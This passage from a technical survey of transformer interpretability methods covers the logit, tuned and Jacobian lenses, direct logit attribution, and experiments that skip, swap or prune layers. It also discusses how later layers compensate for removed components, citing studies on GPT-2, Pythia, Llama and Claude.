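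Freezing the normalisation scale can make direct logit attribution overstate a layer's effect. Suppose the final state is (6, 8), normalisation scales it to length 1, and one layer supplied (3, 4) of it. Direct logit attribution assigns half of each logit to this layer (0.3 for A and 0.4 for B). But without the layer's update, the state would be (3, 4), which also normalises to (0.6, 0.8), so removing the update from the final state leaves both logits unchanged. The method therefore attributes part of the logits to updates that only lengthen the stream. This is most likely to happen with late layers that have a positive update cosine.

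In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. They compared each head's direct logit attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and normalised again. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, where the two measures are algebraically equal, the discrepancy was zero.

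Both quantities cover only the direct effect. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates this from the indirect effect, which is the effect an update has by changing what later layers compute. The two can work against each other. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that in a four-layer transformer, six of the eight heads in the third layer together typically erased about 91% of a vector written by one head in the first layer. When they removed the first head's output from the later heads' input, most of the erasure stopped, so the later heads were responding to what the first one had written.

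Direct logit attribution still indicated that the first head contributed to predictions. For the text "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it showed the head raising the logit for "bottom" relative to "top". But this apparent contribution did not change when the head was given unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the sentence. Across a sample of texts, the contributions of the first head and the erasing heads were strongly anticorrelated (−0.70). A layer profile of this model would appear to show the first layer supporting an answer and the third opposing it, although the two are mostly writing and clearing temporary information.

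The opposite error occurs when an early update matters only after later processing. An early layer might retrieve the fact that a text is about Paris, which a later MLP turns into the word "France". The logit lens does not count the early layer's contribution to "France", although the prediction depends on it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks this as the most serious error in projecting early heads directly, ahead of changes made by later attention heads and rescaling by normalisation. In principle, a learned linear map could correct the other two errors, but no linear readout can reproduce a later MLP's nonlinear computation.

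## Correcting the readout with tuned and Jacobian lenses

A linear map can correct a readout if later layers keep the same content but store it along different directions. Belrose and colleagues blamed this drift for some of the logit lens's failures and measured it in Pythia 12B. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the states, which records how the coordinates vary together, and then took the cosine similarity between pairs of these matrices. Unlike CKA, this comparison can detect a rotation. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 5 dominated the first results. After the researchers removed them, similarity fell smoothly with the distance between layers.

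### The tuned lens

The tuned lens puts a trained map between each layer's state and the unembedding. For layer l, the map consists of a matrix A_l and a vector b_l:

```
tuned_l = softmax( W_U Norm( A_l h_l + b_l ) )
loss_l  = average over tokens of KL( p_L || tuned_l )
```

The vector b_l is a learned constant that stands in for the remaining updates. The matrix A_l translates between directions. Training starts with A_l as the identity and b_l as zero, which is the logit lens, and adjusts only these two. Belrose and colleagues ran 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each. They trained the lens to match the model's own output rather than the actual next word, to keep the lens from learning things about language that the model hasn't learned.

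The number of entries in each A_l is the square of the state's length, so the matrices become large in models with long states. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* that a full set for the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B would have 33.8 billion parameters.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tested. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, they kept the model's last layer in both lenses, so the trained map only had to produce input that layer could use. The tuned lens was also much less biased towards particular tokens. For the smallest BLOOM model, they tried both lenses with and without the last layer, and the tuned lens did substantially better each time.

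The choice of lens can reverse the sign of a correlation. For each question they gave Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the top answer stopped changing and how late in training the model had settled on that answer. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

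A map trained for one layer usually works almost as well on nearby layers, as expected if directions drift gradually. It can also keep working after the model is trained further. On chat conversations, maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

A trained readout can rely on patterns in the state that the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal checks. In one, they searched for the direction whose erasure changes the lens's output most, then for the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Erasing a direction means setting the state's component along it to its average value. They then erased each direction inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.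 No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model, though even directions that barely affected the lens had some effect on the model.

In the other check, the researchers tested whether the lens's output and the model's change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most influential directions at one position with values from another text, then compared the resulting changes in the lens's probabilities and the model's. The changes agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. For both lenses, agreement was weaker at earlier layers, where the correction matters most.

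### Can the lens supply the answer?

Training on the model's own output stops the lens from learning answers that the model doesn't have, but the lens can still learn to compute what the remaining layers would compute. If those layers only applied a linear map to the state at one position, the best A_l would be that map, and the lens would show the final answer before the layers had run. Real layers are not linear, but Salfati's and Whipp's results suggest that some in the smallest GPT-2 come close.

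Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output without showing that step. They call the lens's training objective correlational because it rewards anything in the state that predicts the output.

The causal checks don't rule this out. Suppose a state contains "spider" and the model will later work out that the answer is "8". Erasing "spider" lowers the probability of "8" both in the model's output and in the readout of a tuned lens that has learned to associate the two, so the lens passes both checks even though the model has not yet computed the answer. A tuned-lens profile therefore shows when the output becomes linearly predictable from the state, which can be some layers before the model computes it.

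### Common words in early layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and recorded the top token at every layer. In Pythia, the top token at layer 1 was one of the ten most common tokens in the text more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% for the final predictions. About 80% of these early readings differed from the final prediction. When the top token at layer 1 was outside the hundred most common, the final prediction was almost always different. The other models showed similar trends.

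Gupta and colleagues call this "Guess-then-Refine", meaning that the model begins with statistical guesses and replaces them as it takes in more context. But the guesses could also come from the lens. Suppose an early state contains nothing useful about the next token. The lens's training loss is then lowest if it gives the same distribution at every position, namely the average of the model's final outputs. If "the" has the highest average probability, say 5%, it will be the top token at every position. The vector b_l alone can produce this result.

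Gupta and colleagues offer three reasons to think that the guesses are the model's:

- **Average probabilities.** The tuned lens gives common tokens about the same average probability at intermediate layers as the final output does. But a lens that ignored the state and always returned the average output would pass this test perfectly.
- **Confinement to early layers.** They argue that a bias from training would affect all layers, since every layer's map has the same loss. However, a learned default would only determine the top token where the state adds little information, which is also in the early layers.
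- **Retraining.** They trained a new lens in which "the" counted a thousandth as often in the loss. It was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers of Pythia.

The retraining result is the best evidence of the three, though common words may have similar unembedding vectors, in which case an offset that raises the scores of "of" and "and" would also raise the score of "the". The logit lens can't resolve this because it mostly shows rare tokens in early layers, which Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute to its failure to decode those layers. Their results support the claim that early states contain little linearly decodable information about the next word, but it is much less clear whether the model itself predicts "the" at layer 1.

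### Function words, facts and multiple choice

The same doubt applies to the finding that easy words need fewer layers. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average in Pythia and Llama 3 8B. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, this happened closer to layer 20. But a lens that always predicted "the" would also rank every "the" first at layer 1. Gupta and colleagues got a similar pattern when they recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks instead of the first time, but a lens with a constant prediction would produce that too.

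Facts are a better test, because the answers are mostly names. With one-token answers, the correct token first appeared around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer didn't appear until about layer 25 in both models. Later tokens appeared at earlier layers. In three-token answers, Pythia's first, second and third tokens appeared around layers 27, 20 and 12. This makes sense, since "City" is easy to predict after "New York".

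These figures cover only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the last token of a two- or three-token answer still appeared at an earlier layer than the first, but longer answers no longer took more layers to start than one-token answers. The evidence that longer facts are harder to start is therefore weaker than the evidence that they get easier to continue. Tokenisers also tend to give common words a single token, so one-token answers may appear at earlier layers partly because they are more common.

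For questions with a fixed set of answers, the models appeared to work in two stages. The valid options (A to D, or "positive" and "negative") rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, and their order kept changing in later layers. In Pythia's sentiment task, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues checked this without using the lens. They ran a model on a sentiment question, took its state at the answer position, and inserted that state at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one. In GPT2-XL, Pythia and Llama 2, the switch came at about the layer the tuned lens had predicted, which was the first layer whose top tokens were exactly the valid options.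 In Llama 3 8B the prediction was wrong, because near misses such as "neutral" kept the valid options from filling the top ranks until later.

This is good evidence that the type of answer is settled at the answer position partway through the model. It is weaker evidence on whether the later layers choose between the options, because a state that already contained a final decision for "positive" would produce the same result when inserted.

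### Differences between training runs

Since a tuned lens is itself a trained model, its profile could depend on the random seed. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained lenses for the smallest GPT-2 with three seeds for each of five training methods. The average KL divergence varied little between seeds, both over all layers and over the first four, with standard deviations of at most 0.04 nats. For the standard lens, the all-layer average was about 0.54 nats. At the last of the twelve layers they read, the same lens's KL divergence ranged from 0.039 to 0.049 across seeds, a difference of only 0.01 nats but about a quarter of the value. The overall shape of a KL profile is therefore fairly reliable, but small differences between models in the last layers could be noise.

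The top token is less stable than the KL divergence. Pettyjohn and colleagues also trained lenses with a restricted form of A_l. One had as many parameters as the standard lens and matched the model equally well, with an average KL of 0.54, but the two lenses agreed on the top token only 79% of the time on average. With a version that had a sixth of the parameters, agreement was 57% at the first layer they read and 89% at the last. Single words decoded from early layers therefore deserve particular caution.

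An undertrained lens also distorts a profile by making the model appear further from its final answer than it is. After 250 training steps, the GPT-2 lenses' KL was 12 to 35% higher than after 1,000 steps under the same schedule.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens replaces the trained map with a measurement of how changes to the state affect the output. Write h_l(t) for the state at position t. If someone changes it slightly, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final states at that position and, through attention, at later ones. To first order, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes this effect. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes with coordinate j of h_l(t). The lens uses the average of these matrices:

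```
J_l = average over prompts, t, and t' >= t  of  dh_L(t') / dh_l(t)
jacobian_l = softmax( W_U Norm( J_l h_l ) )
```

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general tendency to make the model say a word with how that prompt uses the concept. Averaging is meant to keep only the general tendency. The average also includes effects on later positions, so a word can score highly even if the model would say it only several tokens later.

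If J_l is the identity, the Jacobian lens equals the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last few layers and diverge in earlier ones. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no trained offset that could supply common words by default.

The published code differs slightly from the formula. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the code sums over the later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where states have unusual statistics. Normalisation removes the change of scale, but a sum still gives more weight to positions followed by more text than an average at each position would.

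### Three readings of one state

A small example shows how the three lenses can read three different words from the same state. Suppose every text is about one of ten countries, all equally common, and a tenth of the texts about each country ask for its capital. Let x_i be 1 for the country in question and 0 for the others, and let q be 1 if the text asks for the capital. The last layer turns the state into these logits:

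```
logit of country i    = 5 * x_i * (1 - q)
logit of its capital  = 5 * x_i * q
```

Suppose a text describes France without naming it and asks for the capital. Just before the last layer, the state contains x_France = 1 and q = 1, but nothing that represents Paris. Suppose also that this layer stores France along the direction that the unembedding maps to "Spain", and q along a direction that has no effect on the unembedding's output.

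The logit lens outputs "Spain". An affine map can't multiply x_i by q, but it can add them. If it gives each capital a score of 5x_i + 5q and each country a score of 5x_i + 5(1 − q), the top-scoring token is correct for every text. Training would favour a map like this, so the tuned lens outputs "Paris".

The Jacobian lens averages the rates of change over all texts. A country's logit changes with x_i at the rate 5(1 − q), which averages 4.5, and with q at the rate −5x_i, which averages −0.5. For capitals, both rates average 0.5. France therefore gets 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 and Paris gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

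| Readout | Top token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Spain | 13% |
| Tuned lens | Paris | 94% |
| Jacobian lens | France | 70% |
| Model's output | Paris | 89% |

The logit lens shows what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. The tuned lens gives the best linear prediction of the final output from that layer's state, and the Jacobian lens shows which word that state would promote across texts in general. If "Paris" counts as the answer, the answer appears one layer earlier with the tuned lens than with the other two. The example leaves out normalisation and later positions.

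Gurnee and colleagues give a real case with the same structure. They asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the state's "spider" and "ant" components, the answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap produced the intended new answer in 70% of 50 similar prompts. The logit lens shows many of the same intermediate steps but is less reliable in earlier layers.

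Exchanging the intermediate concepts, such as "spider", took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence that later layers depend on a result from earlier ones, and it counts against the objection that the "spider" direction already contains some "8".

The Jacobian lens can show the steps of a longer calculation in order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" on Claude Opus 4.5, it showed 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments found that the same depths matter for the calculation.

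### What averaging keeps

An average of matrices need not behave like any of them. For example, if the Jacobian for one text rotates a state by 90 degrees and the Jacobian for another rotates it by −90 degrees, both preserve its length, but their average is zero. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared individual and average Jacobians in four open models and found that their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, could differ greatly.

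They show that how strongly an average Jacobian transmits a direction is the product of three quantities: the average size of the direction's effect on the final states, the consistency of that effect across later positions, and its consistency across contexts. Both consistency measures lie between 0 and 1. The lens therefore gives more weight to concepts with a large, consistent effect wherever they occur. In the country example, "France" usually promotes "France" and only sometimes "Paris", so the average keeps the country and mostly loses the capital.

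This makes the lens useful for finding topics and intermediate concepts, but a poor measure of everything a layer does. Ostrow and colleagues point out that it will tend to miss information that changes from word to word, such as syntax. They also prove that a favoured direction can account for any share of the state's variance, however small. Gurnee and colleagues found that sparse combinations of Jacobian-lens directions explained at most 10% of the variance in Claude's states. In one of their tests, Claude broke lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, but numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the line's length.

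The mathematical analysis by Ostrow and colleagues averages only over later positions, whereas the original lens also includes the effect on the current one. This difference could matter because *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds the derivatives concentrated on the current position and a few special positions. It treats the rest as noise and proposes leaving them out. But Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold even when they use only effects on the current token.

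Another way to reduce the noise is to reintroduce training. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which averages Jacobians separately within eight groups of similar states and then combines them. Its weights are trained on tasks with known intermediate steps so that the lens shows those steps. This could create the opposite risk to the tuned lens's, since the J++-lens may show an intermediate step because its developers trained it to.

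### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues use the Jacobian lens to divide Sonnet 4.5's layers into three bands. They measured 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so each layer number is a percentage of the model's depth.

| Layers | Typical readout |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 38 | noisy and mostly uninterpretable |
| about 38 to 92 | abstract concepts that persist across neighbouring tokens |
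| about 92 to 100 | the next token |

Several statistics change near these boundaries. Through most of the early band, the lens almost never predicts the model's next token. Its accuracy rises slowly through the middle band and then jumps in the last few layers. The same word is much more likely to remain the lens's top prediction from one position to the next in the middle band than in the other two. CKA between the sets of Jacobian-lens directions at different layers also shows three blocks. The boundaries are probably less sharp than they look, since the researchers measured only some of the layers, and in some other models the change is more gradual.

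All of these statistics come from the lens, so the early band could be unreadable because the lens fails there. A change in an early layer passes through more layers before reaching the output, so its effects in different texts have more chances to diverge and cancel. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found evidence that distance matters in models that run the same layers several times. When the lens targeted the end of each pass, readings got stronger towards each target in a sawtooth pattern, and the paper warns that distance to the target alone can create apparent changes across depth. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant called the R-Lens, which limits the build-up of errors when computing the derivatives and reads earlier layers more cleanly. Some of the noise in the early band therefore probably comes from the method.

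Gurnee and colleagues tested the lower boundary without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. At each layer, they measured where the resulting state lay on the line between the states produced by the two unmixed embeddings. In the early layers, its position changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's state until the mixture reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other's.

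Something in the model changes at that depth, but content appears earlier. With an unambiguous input, the country was already readable through the lens after the first few layers. With an ambiguous input, the lens showed neither country until about layer 38, although the state's position on the line shows that it already contained information about both.

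## Skipping, swapping and removing layers

Lenses decode what a state contains, but a state can carry information that no later layer uses. To test whether a model depends on a layer's update, and which other layers depend on it, researchers skip or move the layer, run the rest of the model again and compare the result with the original run.

Interventions differ in what they take away. For two neighbouring layers i and j, Kim and Lim's interaction term d_ij(h) is the part of layer j's update that depends on layer i having run first. With h for the state before the pair, the common interventions give:

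| Intervention | State after the pair | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | h + g_i(h) + g_j(h) + d_ij(h) | nothing |
| Skip layer i | h + g_j(h) | layer i's update and the interaction |
| Run both in parallel | h + g_i(h) + g_j(h) | the interaction |
| Swap them | h + g_i(h) + g_j(h) + d_ji(h) | the interaction, with the reverse one in its place |

Skipping a layer can do harm by removing both its own contribution to the output and whatever later layers would have computed from it. Swapping layers or running them in parallel keeps what each layer would add by itself and changes only how the layers interact.

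### Skipping one layer of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues separated the two kinds of harm by recording every later update as well as the output. They ran ten GSM8K problems through the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, then ran them again with one layer s skipped. With a prime for values from the second run, they computed

```
skipping layer s:        h'_s = h'_(s-1)
effect on layer l > s:   |u_l - u'_l| / |u_l|
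effect on the output:    |p - p'|
```

where p and p' are the output probabilities. For each pair of layers they kept the largest value over all tokens and problems.

Skipping a layer changed later updates considerably if the layer was in the first half of the model, and much less if it was in the second half. The output probabilities changed by about the same amount in both cases. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important but mostly independent work on the current prediction.

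In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effects only at later positions. The second half of the model now had almost no effect on later layers, apart from a few layers at the very top, and it affected future predictions much less than the first half did. Some of this decline is inevitable, because a layer's output can reach later positions only through the attention sublayers above it, so the top layer can't affect them. But layer 41 has 39 attention sublayers above it, and they seem to use little of its output.

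Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum over tokens because a late layer might matter only in the rare cases that need deep computation. Using the maximum strengthens the finding of low influence, since even the most affected token changed little, but it weakens the finding about the output. A late layer scores as high as an early one if a single token in ten problems changes as much, even if the typical token hardly changes.

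Late layers could also have low influence because their relative updates are smaller, and removing a small update changes the input of later layers only slightly. The layers would still be nearly independent in practice, but that wouldn't mean they are insensitive to each other's output.

Skipping an early layer has a further advantage in this test: its effects accumulate, as every affected layer passes its own changes on. A local variant avoids this by removing the update of layer s from the input of one later layer at a time:

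```
local effect of s on l = | g_l( h_(l-1) ) - g_l( h_(l-1) - u_s ) | / |u_l|
```

Kim and Lim measured this ratio for neighbouring layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, it shows pairs of layers in which the later layer directly uses the earlier one's output, and these pairs are not always close together. When the measurement is restricted to future tokens, it shows a few isolated pairs with a strong connection. Csordás and colleagues take these pairs as signs of mechanisms such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

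Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave similar results to the 70B model, as did Qwen 3 8B and 14B, though less clearly. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the layers before about layer 40 hardly used each other's results from earlier tokens. Then a single layer seemed to bring in most of the information from earlier tokens at once, and from that point on all the preceding layers mattered. Much of a model's work across tokens can therefore happen well past its middle layer.

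### Lad et al.'s deletions, swaps and four stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then tested the models on a million tokens of varied text. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions.

Unlike changes to the middle layers, deleting or moving the first layer severely damaged every model and made its predictions very uncertain. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding and converts the token into the form that the other layers use.

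Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. According to the table above, this means that what each layer adds by itself generally matters more than which of the two runs first. The layers may still affect each other, because a swap also does little harm when the two interaction terms are large but similar.

From these results and several measurements on ordinary runs, Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages:

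| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | joins pieces of words and names into units | attention mostly to nearby tokens; great sensitivity to deletion |
| Feature engineering | builds features such as the meaning of an ambiguous word | simple classifiers read word meaning best from middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | turns features into likely next tokens | the logit lens becomes more certain; "prediction neurons" appear |
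| Residual sharpening | removes features that blur the prediction | "suppression neurons" and longer MLP outputs |

Prediction neurons are MLP neurons that strongly raise the logits of particular tokens, and suppression neurons lower them. Prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of a model's depth, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. In one test of the ensembling idea, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the activity of such neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used groups of prediction neurons did better than those that used any single neuron.

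Deleting and swapping layers supports a much simpler division, between layers at either end of the model, which are sensitive to these changes, and middle layers, which are robust to them. The proposed boundary between building features and making predictions lies within the robust middle, so the evidence for it comes from the classifiers, the neuron counts and the logit lens. Lad and colleagues also say that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer can contribute to several stages.

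### Rearranging the middle of Llama 2

*Transformer Layers as Painters* changed many layers at once. Its experiments left the first and last few layers of Llama 2 7B alone and altered everything in between, again without retraining. The test scores, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model, put the changes in this order, from least to most harmful:

1. running the middle layers in parallel, three times over;
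2. running them in random order;
3. running them in reverse order;
4. running them in parallel once;
5. skipping them;
6. replacing each of them with a copy of the centre layer.

The last result shows that the middle layers perform different operations on a shared representation, since scores fell quickly to the level of guessing when copies of one layer replaced the others. The similarity of their states alone might have suggested that they all do the same thing. The gap between random and reverse order suggests that order matters somewhat, since a random order keeps about half of all pairs of layers in their original sequence and a reversed one keeps none.

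The poor result for a single parallel pass is harder to interpret, because the experiment averaged the layers' outputs. With M layers in parallel, the result is

```
h + ( g_1(h) + g_2(h) + ... + g_M(h) ) / M
```

Because the layers' updates are averaged, a block of ten layers adds only a tenth of their sum. Calvo González and colleagues kept the full sum and lost much less performance. The averaging may be why parallel layers did worse than reversed ones, a result the paper calls curious. It also offers a simpler explanation for why the best number of passes grows in proportion to the size of the block. A block of M layers needs about M passes to add the full sum, whether or not the layers use each other's output.

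### Pruning and the loss of mathematics

Engineers skip layers permanently, or prune them, to make models smaller and faster. Men and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, choose the layers to remove by Block Influence, which measures how much a layer turns the state:

```
Block Influence of layer l = 1 - average over tokens of cos( h_(l-1), h_l )
```

Block Influence is measured on ordinary runs and used to estimate the effect of removing a layer without removing it. The toy model's three layers have scores of 0.29, 0 and 0.02. Removing layer 2 leaves B's lead over A at 0.5, so its score correctly indicates that the layer can be removed. But removing layer 3 eliminates the lead, even though its score is nearly as low. When Gahtan and colleagues skipped eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B, chosen by essentially the same criterion, perplexity rose more than tenfold.

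Removing layers can seem less harmful when measured with multiple-choice tests. Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but that performance on mathematics fell. *Transformer Layers as Painters* also found a weakness in mathematics. Under most of its changes, scores fell most steeply on GSM8K, a maths test, and ARC, a set of science exam questions. GSM8K was also the only test on which scores didn't decline gradually when the layers ran in parallel.

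*Transformer Layers as Painters* proposes that the difference arises because reasoning depends on steps in a particular order, while tests of common sense don't. Another possible reason is that GSM8K requires a long written solution, in which one wrong token can spoil the answer. If a damaged model picks the original token 95% of the time and each departure is fatal, it will complete a 100-token solution correctly about 0.6% of the time. Many departures are harmless, so the actual rate would be higher, but a small loss per token can still become a large loss per problem. The paper also describes an earlier pruning study in which models remained worse at long responses even after retraining, which is consistent with solution length being a factor. Length doesn't explain the decline on ARC, which has short answers, so order-dependent steps may still be part of the reason.

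### The effective layer horizon

Another intervention measures how far back a layer depends on earlier layers. Each sublayer receives only the outputs of the previous k layers instead of the whole residual stream. The effective layer horizon is the smallest k that leaves the model's output or abilities essentially unchanged.

A short horizon would mean that layers rely mainly on the results of the layers just before them. Information from the first layers could then reach the output only through a long chain of layers, which would be evidence against the view of a transformer as an ensemble of shallow networks. But if some useful paths run straight from the embedding to the last layer, the horizon must be as long as the model.

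The smallest GPT-2 seemed too shallow to have a horizon shorter than its full depth. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, loss was almost 9 at the shortest horizon and fell smoothly towards its normal value of 3.14 as the horizon k increased, with the steepest drop between 10 and 25 layers. Older outputs therefore appear to matter less, as expected if the growing residual stream dilutes earlier layers' contributions. Because the curve is smooth, there is no obvious point at which the output becomes "essentially unchanged", so any single figure for the horizon depends on how much extra loss one accepts.

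The curve also flattens for the trivial reason that each increase in k changes the input of fewer layers. A limit of 25 layers, for example, has no effect on the first 25 layers, because none of them has more than 25 layers before it. Imposing the limit only on layers above the largest k tested would avoid this, but it would leave the lower layers unexamined.

### Later layers that compensate

The main difficulty with all these experiments is that other layers can compensate for a missing one, so skipping a layer may do little harm even if it contributes a lot to the output on an ordinary run.

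*The Hydra Effect*, from Google DeepMind, compares two measures of an attention sublayer's importance to the model's top token. The direct effect is the sublayer's direct logit attribution for that token. The total effect is how much the token's logit falls when the sublayer's output is replaced with one from an unrelated prompt and the later layers are run again. The experiments used 1,209 factual prompts and a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

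For most prompts and layers, the total effect of a removal was smaller than the direct effect, even though a removal also deprives later layers of information. When attention at layer 18 was removed, for example, attention at layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the logit of the top token, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a sublayer that adds 1 to the logit would appear to add only about 0.3 if measured by its total effect.

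A small total effect can mean two very different things about the ordinary run. Suppose a layer writes x, and a later layer can respond to it:

| | Later layer adds, if x is there | Later layer adds, if x is missing | Result in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −x | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | x | x |

Removing the first layer leaves the prediction unchanged with both erasure and backup. With erasure, the layer's output never reaches the prediction. With backup, the layer normally supplies the whole answer, but another layer supplies it when the first is removed.

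Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation on general text and for single attention heads, in several model families. It was incomplete and very uneven, sometimes exceeding the original contribution. Some of it came from normalisation alone. Removing a head usually shortens the final state, and because normalisation divides by a smaller number, every remaining contribution grows. If S is the normal divisor and S' the divisor after the removal, then

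```
change in logit = (S/S' - 1) * logit + (S/S') * (change in direct effect)
```

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and the ratio S/S' is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. This offset isn't a backup system, since no later layer has to do anything differently.

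Newer work suggests that much of the remaining compensation was also there before the removal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, then changed those neurons' activity in steps from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict. The contributions of later components mostly changed linearly, whereas backups would be expected to switch on once the signal became weak. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. On this account, these components already oppose the verdict before the signal is removed, and removing it ends that opposition.

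The proportions Ahmad and colleagues found may not hold elsewhere, because they studied mainly one task and chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. But *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar opposition between whole layers. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, though not in GPT-2 or Phi, the updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. Updates from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or positively related.

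Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the previous layer's update by rescaling that update in the layer's input. Doubling it made the layer's own update oppose it more, in a nearly linear way. Removing it often made the similarity between the two updates positive, meaning that the layer added back a little of what was missing. Skipping a layer in these models therefore removes an update that the next layer would have partly reversed, which is one reason the damage can be smaller than the update's size suggests.

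In the directions that carried most of a layer's update, the next layer tended either to cancel the change completely or to reinforce it by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next one, which has more context, removes the wrong ones, but they didn't test this directly.

Compensation also varies with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They compared six Pythia models when the removal directly reduced the correct name's lead by 0.5 logits. The rest of the network more than made up for this loss in the 410-million-parameter model, but about 0.38 logits of it remained in the 12-billion-parameter model. The smaller model had heads that normally held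 the correct name back by about a quarter of its lead, compared with 5% in the larger one, so it could recover more by reducing that suppression.

This result covers one task and a few heads, but it is a reason to be wary of comparing small and large models by how well they perform after a removal. A layer could look more important in the large model only because the other layers compensate less.

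How compensation affects the result for Llama 3.1 70B is less clear. Csordás and colleagues' measurements would register any response by later layers as a change in those layers' updates, and these changes were small in the second half of the model. Yet in the Chinchilla model, compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, well into the second half. The two findings come from different models and kinds of text, but both could hold for the same model, because a change that is small compared with the length of an update can still have a large effect on one token's logit if it points in the right direction. Late layers may therefore affect the answer less independently than the lengths of the changes suggest.

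### States the model never saw

Skipping a layer also gives the next layer an input unlike those it received in training, which can do much more damage than the loss of information alone. Some of what a layer adds is the same for every text, and later layers may rely on it. Massive activations are the extreme case. They can be replaced with a few constants but not with zeros, so skipping the layer that creates them would make that layer look indispensable.

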